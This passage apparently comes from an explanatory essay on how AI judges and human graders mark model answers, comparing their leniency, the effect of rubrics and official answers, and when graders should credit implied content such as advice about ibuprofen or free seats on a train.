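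AI judges were more lenient than people in some comparisons and stricter in others. In the interview study, the AI judge's average scores were about 0.9 points higher than people's on a five-point scale, although the two used different criteria. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) reports that an AI judge gave lesson activities nearly maximum scores on several criteria and was less discerning than expert teachers. But mathematicians were more generous than two AI judges towards proofs that left standard steps unstated.

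Some of this variation probably comes from the instructions. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), AI judges gave higher scores and agreed less when they had no rubric. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer. With an official answer, a judge can compare texts instead of deciding what a plausible answer probably got right.

### What literal marking costs

If a developer told graders, human or AI, to credit only what an answer states, they would stop giving the train answer credit for free seats, but they would also penalise good answers. If a user asks "Does the 14:05 go to Boston?" and the model replies "Yes", the user will understand, even though the reply mentions neither a train nor a city. A model trained on such literal grading would learn to repeat the question and state the obvious, which breaks Grice's maxim of Quantity and wastes the user's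 time.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) compares a strict policy for AI graders with a more liberal one. The strict graders penalised missing justifications and ambiguous notation, and sometimes withheld credit from students whose ideas were partly correct. The liberal policy gives credit for a valid idea even if the student expresses it imperfectly. The rubric itself can also be too strict. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) warns against criteria that require one method when several would work, or that deduct points for reasonable expressions of uncertainty. A criterion of the second kind would penalise a model for truthfully saying that it couldn't see live timetables.

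The German instructions for an AI judge in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) are a compromise. They forbid the judge to add implicit statements, but let it accept synonyms, equivalent technical wording and obvious typing errors if the intended meaning is beyond doubt. When in doubt, the judge must give the lower mark. Under these rules, "Switch from ibuprofen to paracetamol" should earn the points for stopping the drug, and "Ask your doctor about alternatives" should not. "People with kidney disease shouldn't take ibuprofen" might or might not earn them, depending on whether the judge counts its application to the patient as an implicit statement.

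*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, proposes having an AI judge quote from the answer and a program check the quotations. This prevents the judge from crediting words that aren't there, but it can't check the judge's interpretation. The judge could quote "Ask your doctor about alternatives" accurately and still count it as an instruction to stop.

A better rule would depend on what could make the inference wrong. A grader who takes "People with kidney disease shouldn't take ibuprofen" as advice to this patient is interpreting the recommendation, so she doesn't need a record of the model's work. But if she assumes that the 14:05 has free seats, she is adding a fact about the world. A rubric could let graders give points for advice that any patient would understand, but require a booking record before they give any for the seats.
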